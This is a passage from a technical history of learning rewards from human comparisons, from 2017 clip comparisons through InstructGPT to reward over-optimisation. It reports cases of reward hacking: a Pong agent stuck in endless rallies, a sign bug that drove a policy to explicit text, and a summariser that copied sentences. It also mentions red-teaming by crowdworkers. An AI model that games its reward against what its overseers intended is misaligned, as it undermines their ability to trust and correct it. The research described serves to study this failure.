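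Christiano and colleagues made several changes to this method. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which turns the prediction into $0.9\,P(A \succ B) + 0.05$. People sometimes press the wrong key even when the better clip is obvious, but in the original model the chance of an error approaches zero as the gap in reward grows. If the network scores A ten points above B and the person picks B, the original loss is 10 and the adjusted loss is 3, so one mistaken keypress has much less influence on the reward.

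Christiano and colleagues also rescaled the learned reward to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Comparisons of equally long clips can't determine a constant added to the reward of every step. That constant can strongly affect the behaviour of an agent that is able to end an episode early, because a positive constant favours carrying on and a negative one favours stopping. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their tasks for a different reason, which was that ending an episode when a robot falls over gives the agent information about the task that no person has provided.

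The reward was an average over several networks, usually three, each fitted to a different random resampling of the comparisons. To choose which pairs to show the person, the program drew ten times as many as it needed and selected those on which the networks' predictions varied most.

### Two clips or every trajectory

A comparison is much easier to learn from than a demonstration, and the gradients show why. For a demonstrated trajectory $\tau_E$ in the maximum entropy model, and for a comparison in which the person prefers A, they are

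$$\nabla \log P(\tau_E) = \nabla R(\tau_E) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P}\big[\nabla R(\tau)\big]$$

$$\nabla \log P(A \succ B) = \big(1 - P(A \succ B)\big)\,\big(\nabla R(A) - \nabla R(B)\big)$$

The first formula contains an average over every trajectory the expert might have taken. This average changes whenever the reward does, so Wulfmeier and colleagues had to plan again at each update, and Finn and colleagues had to keep the robot practising. The second formula involves only two recorded clips and needs no estimate. The reward model can be trained repeatedly on the same comparisons with the ordinary tools for training a classifier. AIRL's classifier also has only two terms in its denominator, but one of them is the current policy's probability, so a policy has to be trained alongside it.

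The average over trajectories is useful, though, because it helps correct the reward. If the policy for the current reward starts to do something the expert never does, the average includes that behaviour and the next update lowers its reward. Learning from comparisons takes less computation but lacks this correction. If the network gives a high reward to behaviour that nobody has compared, the loss stays the same until a person sees a clip of it, so somebody has to keep watching what the agent does.

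### How well the comparisons worked

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games whose true rewards they knew but hid from the agent. They blacked out the score on the games' screens. For most tasks, contractors answered the questions, taking three to five seconds on each one.

The contractors were told to judge a one-legged hopping robot first on moving to the right, with height as the tie-breaker. For the games, they had to play for five minutes before making comparisons. The experiments therefore show that comparisons can convey a goal somebody has already spelled out, which is a weaker result than showing that they can reveal what people want.

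On the robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. With 1,400 answers from a program that knew the true reward, the agent did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to reward. Human answers were half to fully as efficient as the program's, except on the ant task, where they worked better. The contractors were told to prefer ants that stood upright, which helped more than the true reward's bonus for staying upright.

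The Atari results were more mixed. People made 5,500 comparisons per game.

| Game | Result, compared with training on the true score |
|---|---|
| Pong, BeamRider | Equal or close with 3,300 answers from the program |
| Seaquest | Close in the end with the program's answers, but slower |
| Q*bert | The same with the program's answers; with human answers, the agent never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Clear improvement with the program's answers, but never equal |
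| Enduro | Better with human answers |

In the racing game Enduro, an agent acting at random hardly ever overtakes another car. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, so the agent could start learning before it first succeeded. In Q*bert, short clips may have been too confusing to judge. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five runs, so small differences between the two kinds of results mean little.

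Other tests had no true reward, and Christiano and colleagues made the comparisons themselves. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the hopping robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time. With 800, the cheetah learned to run on one leg. With about 1,300, the Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars, although changes in the background disrupted this.

### Which parts mattered

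Christiano and colleagues tested their method by removing one part at a time, with a program answering the questions instead of people. On some tasks, choosing questions by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random. They had wanted to choose questions by the expected value of the answer, as Akrour's group had done, but left that to later work.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) reports that comparing clips worked much better than comparing single frames on the robot tasks. People needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, and beyond that, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The experiments aimed for the shortest clips at which this initial moment no longer took up most of the judging time.

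"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) also tested training the network to predict each clip's true total reward instead of which of two clips was preferred. This worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied widely in size, which made them harder to predict. On the Atari games, where rewards counted only as positive, negative or zero, neither method was consistently better.

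Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) pointed out in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a comparison leaves out how much better one clip is than the other. They replaced the three possible answers with a scale from 0 to 1 and report higher rewards on simulated robot tasks. But their simulated person computes the strength of a preference from the reward of the better clip alone. Two excellent clips that are almost equally good therefore get a strong preference, so the experiment does not really test whether knowing the size of the difference helps.

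The most consequential change was to collect all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward network then captured only part of the true reward, because the agent soon reached situations that did not occur in those early clips. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same few movements in an endless rally. A reward model trained on such rallies could have learned to give them lower rewards. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training. Researchers later measured the same kind of failure in language models and called it over-optimisation.

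### What had changed since Akrour and Wilson

Christiano and colleagues say they follow the same basic approach as Akrour's group. They describe the differences as the larger scale of their tasks and the changes that scale required. Akrour's group had worked on small discrete problems and continuous problems with four degrees of freedom, using rewards that were linear in a set of features. Christiano and colleagues call these features hand-coded, though some came from clustering sensor readings. The new tasks had dozens of degrees of freedom or used raw images as input. Akrour's experts compared whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

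Christiano and colleagues followed Wilson and colleagues in asking for comparisons between pairs of clips. Wilson and colleagues had defined reward as closeness to an unknown target policy, used simulated experts that answered exactly as their model assumed, and been able to start both clips from the same state. This is rarely possible in an Atari game, so the clips usually began in different situations, and one agent could have the easier start. Christiano and colleagues told the contractors to ignore how the agent had reached its situation and judge only what happened in the clip. The method still worked, though nobody measured how well the contractors followed this instruction.

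Cost was also no longer an obstacle. At the US minimum wage, five hours of human answers for one game cost about $36, and the computing cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues saw little to gain from reducing the human time the method needed.

### Demonstrations as comparisons

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues extended the method to combine comparisons with demonstrations, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) describe in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. The agent first learns to play by imitating a person. The method then reuses the demonstrations as clips and assumes they are better than anything the agent does. Each demonstration therefore provides comparisons without a normalising sum and without asking people extra questions. If the agent becomes the better player, the assumption fails and the reward model must learn from labels that favour the worse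 clip.

T-REX, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and fits a reward function that puts them in the same order, so it doesn't need to assume the demonstrations are good. Because it learns from rankings, Sun and van der Schaar class it with RLHF as a preference-based method. An agent trained on this reward can outperform every demonstrator, because the reward can keep rising beyond the best demonstration.

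Suppose three people drive a lap in 90, 80 and 70 seconds. A method that tries to match the fastest driver would aim for 70 seconds. A reward function that explains the ranking by speed would give an even higher score to a 60-second lap, which nobody has driven. But the ranking alone can't show that speed is the right explanation. If the faster drivers also cut more corners, a reward for cutting corners would fit the ranking just as well, and an agent trained on it would cut more corners than any of the drivers did.

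An agent trained on a person's ratings can outperform that person. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2018 version of TAMER that replaced the weighted sum with a deep network. The trainers also tried the task themselves, and the agent did better than they did.

Leike and colleagues turned this line of work into a research agenda in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, also from 2018. For tasks too complex for the user to judge alone, they suggested using reward modeling to train other agents to help with the judging. A person assessing a long novel might have one agent summarise the plot and another check the prose. This depends on the helpers' tasks being easier to judge than the novel.

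## Reward models built from language models, 2018 to 2022

Much of the early reinforcement learning on text used rewards computed by formula. Researchers scored a machine's translation or summary by its overlap with a human-written one, usually using BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries. Both count shared sequences of words. These formulas need a human-written text for every input, and they are poor at distinguishing good outputs from mediocre ones. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE scores with human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and found that more than half of the summaries with good ROUGE scores were not good according to the human ratings.

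### Ratings or comparisons

The first alternative was to ask people to judge the outputs and train a network to predict their judgements. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested whether ratings or comparisons work better. University students judged English machine translations of German sentences from TED talks. Sixteen rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen compared the same translations in 400 pairs. Agreement between raters was low for both tasks, at 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some students were stricter than others, and adjusting for this, which is possible only with ratings, raised the agreement on ratings to 0.28.

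Kreutzer and colleagues then fitted one network to the ratings and another to the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model for the second. When used as the reward, the network fitted to ratings raised the translation system's BLEU score from 27.0 to 28.1, and the one fitted to comparisons raised it to 27.8. Training directly on the 800 rated translations, with no network to score new ones, gave 27.5. All three scores were well below the 32.5 that the system reached when a formula could check every attempt against a human translation. The networks overfitted easily with so few judgements, so Kreutzer and colleagues added 90,000 other translations that a formula had scored.

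Böhm and colleagues had 2,500 summaries, each rated by five people, and reduced the need for data by using BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn an article and its summary into a list of numbers. They trained only a small network on top. Its scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, compared with 0.32 and 0.35 when two simpler text encoders replaced BERT, and at most 0.29 for ROUGE. Five people then rated summaries of 30 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. They gave an average of 2.52 to a system trained on the learned reward and 2.27 to the best competing system, though the higher-rated system also received a fixed bonus for choosing sentences from the start of the article.

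Böhm and colleagues got slightly better results when the network learned to order pairs of summaries than when it learned to predict their ratings (0.51 against 0.49). But they computed the pairs from the ratings, so their result concerns the loss function and doesn't show whether to ask people for ratings or comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues, whose results seem to disagree, did ask people for both, but on a very small scale.

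In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10, but switched to comparisons because ratings made quality control difficult. They found that two good labellers would often use the scale differently, and that a lazy one could pass the checks by always answering 7 or 8. Scores also drifted during training as labellers got used to the policy's latest output, much as Knox and Stone had suspected of TAMER's trainers.

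### A language model with one number as its output

Ziegler and colleagues, working at OpenAI, also went further than Böhm's group in their use of a pretrained model. They turned the language model itself into the reward function and adjusted all of it. The model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. At each token of a text, it computes a list of 1,280 numbers, and a final layer turns that list into a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, from which come the probabilities of the next token. The construction, which later projects largely kept, goes as follows:

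1. Take a copy of the language model and remove the layer that predicts the next token.
2. Put in its place a linear layer with 1,280 randomly chosen weights, which outputs one number.
3. Feed in a prompt followed by a response, and read off the number at the last token. GPT-2 computes its list at each position from that token and the ones before it, so only the last position can reflect the whole response.
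4. Fit the model to human judgements.
5. Shift and rescale the scores to a standard range, then freeze the model.
6. Train another copy of the language model, the policy, to write responses that score well.

The copies in steps 1 and 6 start out the same, so keeping them as one network with two outputs would save computation. Ziegler and colleagues tried this several times. They had at most 60,000 human judgements for the reward model and two million responses for the policy, and could not train one network well on both.

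In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that the random weights in step 2 and the order of the training data both affected the finished reward model, so they trained between three and ten versions and kept the best. Each version started from a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries, and went through the comparisons only once.

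For the judgements in step 4, Stiennon and colleagues used pairs, with the loss that RankNet had used for search results. Ziegler and colleagues showed four responses at a time and asked for the best, because most of a labeller's effort goes into reading the prompt. If the labeller picks response $b$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp r(x, y_b; \varphi)}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} \exp r(x, y_i; \varphi)}$$

which is Luce's rule with four options. Picking the best of four says nothing about the order of the other three. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labellers rank the responses instead. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, and the usual loss averages over them:

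$$-\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \succ j} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_i; \varphi) - r(x, y_j; \varphi)\big)$$

Böhm and colleagues had already used this average for the summaries of one article. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so without the average a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together also saves computation, because each response appears in $K-1$ pairs but the model has to score it only once.

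### The penalised objective

In step 6 the policy $\pi$ starts as a copy of a reference model $\pi_0$, and training looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x, y; \varphi) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \right]$$

where $D$ is a collection of prompts and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The prompts need no labels, because the reward model supplies the scores. The logarithm is positive for a response that training has made more likely, and its average over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that gives the penalty its name. Ziegler, Stiennon and Ouyang all used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps.

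Stiennon and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.05. A score one point higher, which corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons, then offsets the penalty for a log ratio of 20. In a summary of 40 tokens, a log ratio of 20 means that each token is on average about 1.65 times as likely as under the reference model, and the whole summary about 485 million times as likely. Suppose two summaries are equally likely under the reference model and their scores differ by one point. At the optimum, given by the earlier formula, the policy would produce the higher-scoring one about 485 million times as often, although people would prefer the other 27% of the time. So a penalty of this size doesn't make the policy choose summaries in proportion to how often people prefer them. In practice, policies fall short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum in a test with a known reward and found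 that their policy was still clearly short of it after two million responses.

The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and it discourages the policy from settling on a single response. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge only how cheerful a story's continuation was, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, a policy trained to sound positive wrote things like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

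A coding error showed the separate effects of the reward and the penalty. It reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the policy kept writing natural English while being trained towards the lowest score. The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text as very bad, so the policy learned to produce it. The researchers were asleep at the time, and when they woke up the policy was writing only sexually explicit text, even in response to innocent prompts.

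### Writing as a decision process

Text generation fits the same framework as the thermostat. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token appended. Adding the same token to the same text always gives the same result, so the transitions are known exactly and the only randomness is in the policy. By contrast, Abbeel and Ng needed a simulator for their motorway, and Finn and colleagues had to run trials on a robot arm.

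The reward in this process is zero until the response ends, when the reward model scores it. Stiennon and colleagues also used a discount factor of 1, so the return of a trajectory, apart from the penalty, is $r(x, y; \varphi)$ regardless of the order in which the policy made its good and bad choices. The problem is close to the contextual bandit described earlier, with a single choice among finished responses, and Kreutzer and colleagues treated translation this way. But with GPT-2's vocabulary, there are more than $10^{225}$ possible summaries of 48 tokens to choose from.

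A policy can't list every possible response, so it builds one token by token, and PPO treats each token as a step. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the KL penalty can be split across tokens. A value function can also estimate partway through how good the finished response is likely to be, which gives the policy some guidance before the response is scored. Stiennon and colleagues used a separate network for the value function and initialized it with the reward model's parameters.

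Scoring each response once also avoids a problem with the 2017 method, in which a constant added to the reward of every step could make an agent prolong an episode or cut it short. A constant added to the score changes every response's reward by the same amount, whatever the response's length, so it does not affect which policy is best.

### Copying, and a change in how labellers worked

The policies that Ziegler and colleagues trained to continue stories did well with 5,000 judgements. Labellers preferred their continuations to GPT-2's in 88% of cases when the aim was cheerfulness and in 86% when it was vivid description. For cheerfulness, labellers also preferred these continuations in 77% of cases to those from a policy that used a ready-made classifier of positive product reviews as its reward.

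Summaries were harder to evaluate. The table shows how often labellers preferred the policy's summary to an alternative after the policy was trained with 60,000 judgements each for Reddit posts and news articles.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
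| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The policy mostly copied, which explains the suspicious result that it beat human writers 96% of the time but lost to the first three sentences. It took 71% of its sentences whole from the source when summarising Reddit posts and 98% when summarising news articles, though it did skip greetings and other preamble. Copying made it more truthful. When the researchers checked 30 of its Reddit summaries, 26 contained only what the post supported, compared with 8 of 30 for the policy trained by imitation. The labellers' instructions penalised inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers also looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. The reward model had learned the labellers' preferences, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

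Part of the problem was speed, because Ziegler and colleagues collected most of these judgements while the policy was training and refitted the reward model 19 times. Labellers had to answer quickly, and by the time the system identified a careless one, some of that person's answers had already gone into the reward model. A bug in any part of the system stopped all of it. Judgements collected during training seemed to help with summaries, since labellers preferred the resulting policy about two-thirds of the time to one whose reward model had seen only GPT-2's original output. They made no difference to the story continuations. As a compromise, Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting a large batch of judgements, fitting the reward model, freezing it while the policy trains, and then collecting the next batch on the new policy's output.

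Stiennon and colleagues adopted this approach for Reddit posts and put far more effort into working with the labellers. The researchers made many comparisons themselves before writing the instructions. New labellers received paid training and could later ask questions in a shared chat room. Before each comparison, labellers read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post.

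Agreement between labellers improved from 2019 to 2020. In 2019, two labellers picked the same one of four Reddit summaries 46% of the time, and two researchers did so 61% of the time. In 2020, with two summaries to choose from, two labellers agreed 72% of the time, and two researchers agreed 73% of the time on a subset of the comparisons. Guessing would give 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect agreement is 100, labellers went from 28 to 44, while researchers went from 48 to 46. The task had apparently not become easier, since the researchers' score barely changed, but labellers now agreed with one another nearly as well as researchers did.

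Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model got worse when they left out comparisons that labellers felt unsure about. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not help. A majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually preferred to collect three different comparisons rather than three opinions on the same one.

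Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries and built reward models and policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, of the same design as GPT-3. People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the ones written by Reddit users in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained to imitate human-written summaries. The larger policy did better, and its summaries were still preferred about 65% of the time after correcting for length. It also summarised news articles almost as well as a model trained on news summaries. Because the human feedback took thousands of hours, the researchers were unable to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show that comparisons were the better use of the labellers' time. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy in predicting people's choices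 by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

### From summaries to assistants

In 2021 and 2022, researchers extended the same method from summarization, which has a fairly clear purpose, to models meant to respond to any request.

One worry was that there would be too few human comparisons for such a broad task. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) studies preference model pretraining, an extra stage between ordinary pretraining and fitting to human judgements. ("Preference model" is another name for a reward model fitted to comparisons.) In this stage the model trains on other preference data, so that it can already distinguish better text from worse to some degree before it is fitted to the comparisons for the target task. The study compares two training objectives for this stage, ranking texts and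 classifying them as good or bad.

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, a series of models based on GPT-3, to follow written instructions. Most of their prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions. Nearly half of the prompts asked for new text, such as a story, and only about 4% asked for a summary. Forty contractors, chosen by a screening test, labelled the data. The model learned to imitate their demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The reward model was trained on their rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, which would amount to 198,000 pairs if each ranking covered four responses. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts without labels. The policies had up to 175 billion parameters, while the reward models had no more than 6 billion.

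Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given some worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. People who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the reward model had not merely learned the tastes of the forty labellers who had. Ouyang and colleagues still wrote that they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than with human values in general. Reinforcement learning made the model worse on some standard tests, such as translation from French, but mixing in some of the original next-word training largely fixed this.

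*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) used reward models as large as the policy, with up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers held conversations with a model and saw two possible replies at every turn. Some asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to get the model to do harm, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the *more* harmful reply. Stiennon and colleagues had trained their labellers to agree with them, but Bai and colleagues mostly let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

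A reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness, or only on judgements of harmlessness, did much worse than chance on the other kind, which means it had learned a pattern that was systematically wrong there. For example, a model that learns from ordinary requests that an answer beats a refusal will also favour an answer to a request for help with a bank robbery. Training on both kinds together solved most of this problem, and larger reward models coped better with the mixture. However, choosing the more harmful reply made the conversations steadily worse, so the data covered bad behaviour thoroughly but contained less about good ways to respond to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

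Bai and colleagues updated the reward model and policy about once a week and gave the new policy to the crowdworkers, so their next comparisons were between better replies. This improved the final models considerably. Crowdworkers preferred the helpful and harmless model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, but Bai and colleagues advised caution about this result because nobody in the test was trying to make the model fail. The training also improved the larger models' results on most standard tests but worsened those of small models.

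Describing writing as a single choice fits conversation less well, because the next state depends on the user's reply, which no one can predict exactly. Comparing two replies at each turn avoids this problem by treating the conversation so far as the prompt. But a clarifying question may be worth asking only because of the answer it makes possible two turns later, and it will get a high score only if the crowdworker thinks that far ahead. TAMER depended on its trainers' foresight in the same way.

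### Compared with inverse reinforcement learning and the 2017 method

Fitting one of these reward models involves no planning, unlike most inverse reinforcement learning. Learning from comparisons of clips had already removed the planning step in 2017, but the reward network and policy were still trained at the same time. With stored comparisons and a frozen reward model, the two can be trained separately, so Stiennon and colleagues could fit ten reward models and discard nine without training a policy on any of them.

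Reward models built from language models use features learned in pretraining, so nobody has to choose them by hand. Christiano and colleagues' networks also learned their own features, but from a few thousand comparisons and the agent's own experience. Later research found that reward models built from language models also inherit some of their base model's values.

The judgements now come from many people. Most classical methods assumed a single expert and treated inconsistent answers as mistakes. With forty contractors, inconsistent answers may also reflect differences of opinion, but the reward model still fits one score to each response. Labellers are also less closely involved in training. Akrour and colleagues' expert watched the robot's latest attempt and ranked it before the next one, while Ouyang and colleagues' labellers ranked responses that mostly came from the imitation-trained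 model, before reinforcement learning had changed it.

A single score for the whole response matches what the labeller judged, but it doesn't show where the response went wrong. A summary that is excellent except for one wrong name gets one number, and it takes many attempts in training to isolate the name as the problem.

The standard recipe for language models drops some precautions that Christiano and colleagues took in 2017. They averaged several reward networks, allowed for a 10% chance of a random answer, and asked people about the agent's behaviour throughout training. The standard recipe trains one network with the plain logistic loss, then freezes it. This risks the kind of failure seen in Pong, because between batches of labels no labeller sees what the policy has started to write, and only the KL penalty keeps the policy near the text that people have judged.

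## Over-optimisation and the testing of reward models, 2020 to 2026

When a policy trains for too long on a frozen reward model, its score from that model can keep rising while its quality by a better standard falls. This is called over-optimisation, and detecting it requires the better standard. Earlier reward-learning researchers often had one because they worked in simulations whose true reward they had written themselves. Developers of language models have no formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so they mostly test a reward model on comparisons kept out of its training data.

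### Measuring a learned reward against a known one

The usual classical test of a learned reward is to train a policy on it and add up the true reward that the policy earns. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways this test can mislead. If the reinforcement learning fails, a good reward looks bad. The test can also miss errors in a bad reward. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The trained agent goes to A and passes the test. If A is later blocked, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

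They proposed measuring the distance between the two reward functions directly, with a method called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The distance has to ignore differences that never change the best policy, such as the terms $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ that caused trouble for AIRL. EPIC's first step removes them by replacing each reward $R$ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

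where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and an action drawn at random. If $R$ contains the extra terms, the part outside the brackets contributes $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. The first two terms inside contribute the opposite, plus some averages of $\Phi$ that the last term cancels. The second step takes a collection of transitions and computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

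The distance $D$ is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and these harmless terms, and 1 for exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues proved that optimising the wrong reward lowers an agent's return by at most $16K\,\|R\|\,D/(1-\gamma)$, where $\|R\|$ is the typical size of the true reward. $K$ is at least 1 and grows if the collection contains too few of the transitions the agent makes. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $K = 1$, the limit is $1{,}600\,\|R\|\,D$, so it is useful only when $D$ is very small.

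In practice the distance was more informative than that. The table shows results from the maze that Fu and colleagues had used to test AIRL. Returns closer to zero are better. A program that knew the true reward supplied all the training data.

| Reward used for training | Distance, random movement | Distance, random and expert movement | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
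| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to make the method give a misleading result. Mirage equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. An agent moving at random rarely goes there, so in the first column Mirage scores better than the reward learned from comparisons, even though a policy trained on Mirage performs terribly. The mixed collection of transitions exposes the fault because the expert gets past the wall and the random agent then strays from the expert's path. Gleave and colleagues point out that any test that treats the reward as a black box is informative only about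 the transitions it includes.

Later papers found further weaknesses in EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC's first step evaluates a learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is sound, meaning that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of available returns. The limit on loss given above grows with the size of the reward, which can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same return.

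### Training a second policy on the same reward

The policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards in the table scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. But new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards did badly. Fu and colleagues had reported that the state-only version of AIRL worked in this task, so its success may depend on training details.

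Rewards learned from comparisons can fail in the same way. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a first policy alongside a reward network, much as Christiano and colleagues had done. They then froze the reward network and used it to train a second policy from scratch. In the simulated cheetah task, they trained the first policy for between 1 and 8 million steps in total, using the same number of comparisons each time. Longer training improved the first policy but made the second one worse.

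They hypothesise that a well-practised policy supplies mostly good clips, so the network learns to tell good running from slightly better running but gets few examples of the transition from flailing to running. A new policy has to make that transition first. The effect did not clearly appear in their smaller grid tasks. They also argue that a method whose reward can't train a new policy is really a way of learning a policy rather than a reward. The same doubt had arisen in 2016 over Finn and colleagues' almond-pouring robot.

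Every RLHF run with a frozen reward model is a test of this kind, since the policy trains on a reward fitted earlier. The policy has an easier start than the second cheetah because it begins as a model much like the one that wrote the compared responses. The risk comes later, as the policy's responses become less like those. McKinney and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues, whose reward model predicted people's choices less accurately the more highly it scored the responses.

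### A reward model in place of people

Tracking this decline in detail with human judges would take an enormous number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the judges with InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised responses against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

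They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks one. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$ the divergence has a formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 5.9 for 1,000 responses and only 10 for 60,000. The gold scores, measured from the starting policy's average, fitted two curves:

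$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The second curve probably fails for very small $d$, where its slope becomes infinite.

To find where the best-of-$n$ curve peaks, set its slope to zero:

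$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0, \qquad d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, a divergence of 4, which means choosing from about 147 responses. Choosing from 22,000 responses raises $d$ to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75, about the same as choosing from six. At $d = 4$, the whole gain is lost. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so the two peaks aren't comparable on this scale.

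For both methods, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the proxy's size, so a larger reward model mainly delayed the downturn. The peak came at almost the same divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, although the larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation.

The amount of data also mattered, but its effect was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, more data gave higher gold scores, but $\alpha$ and $\beta$ followed no clear trend. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, whereas using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially.

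Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the missing trend with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the gain over the starting policy can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

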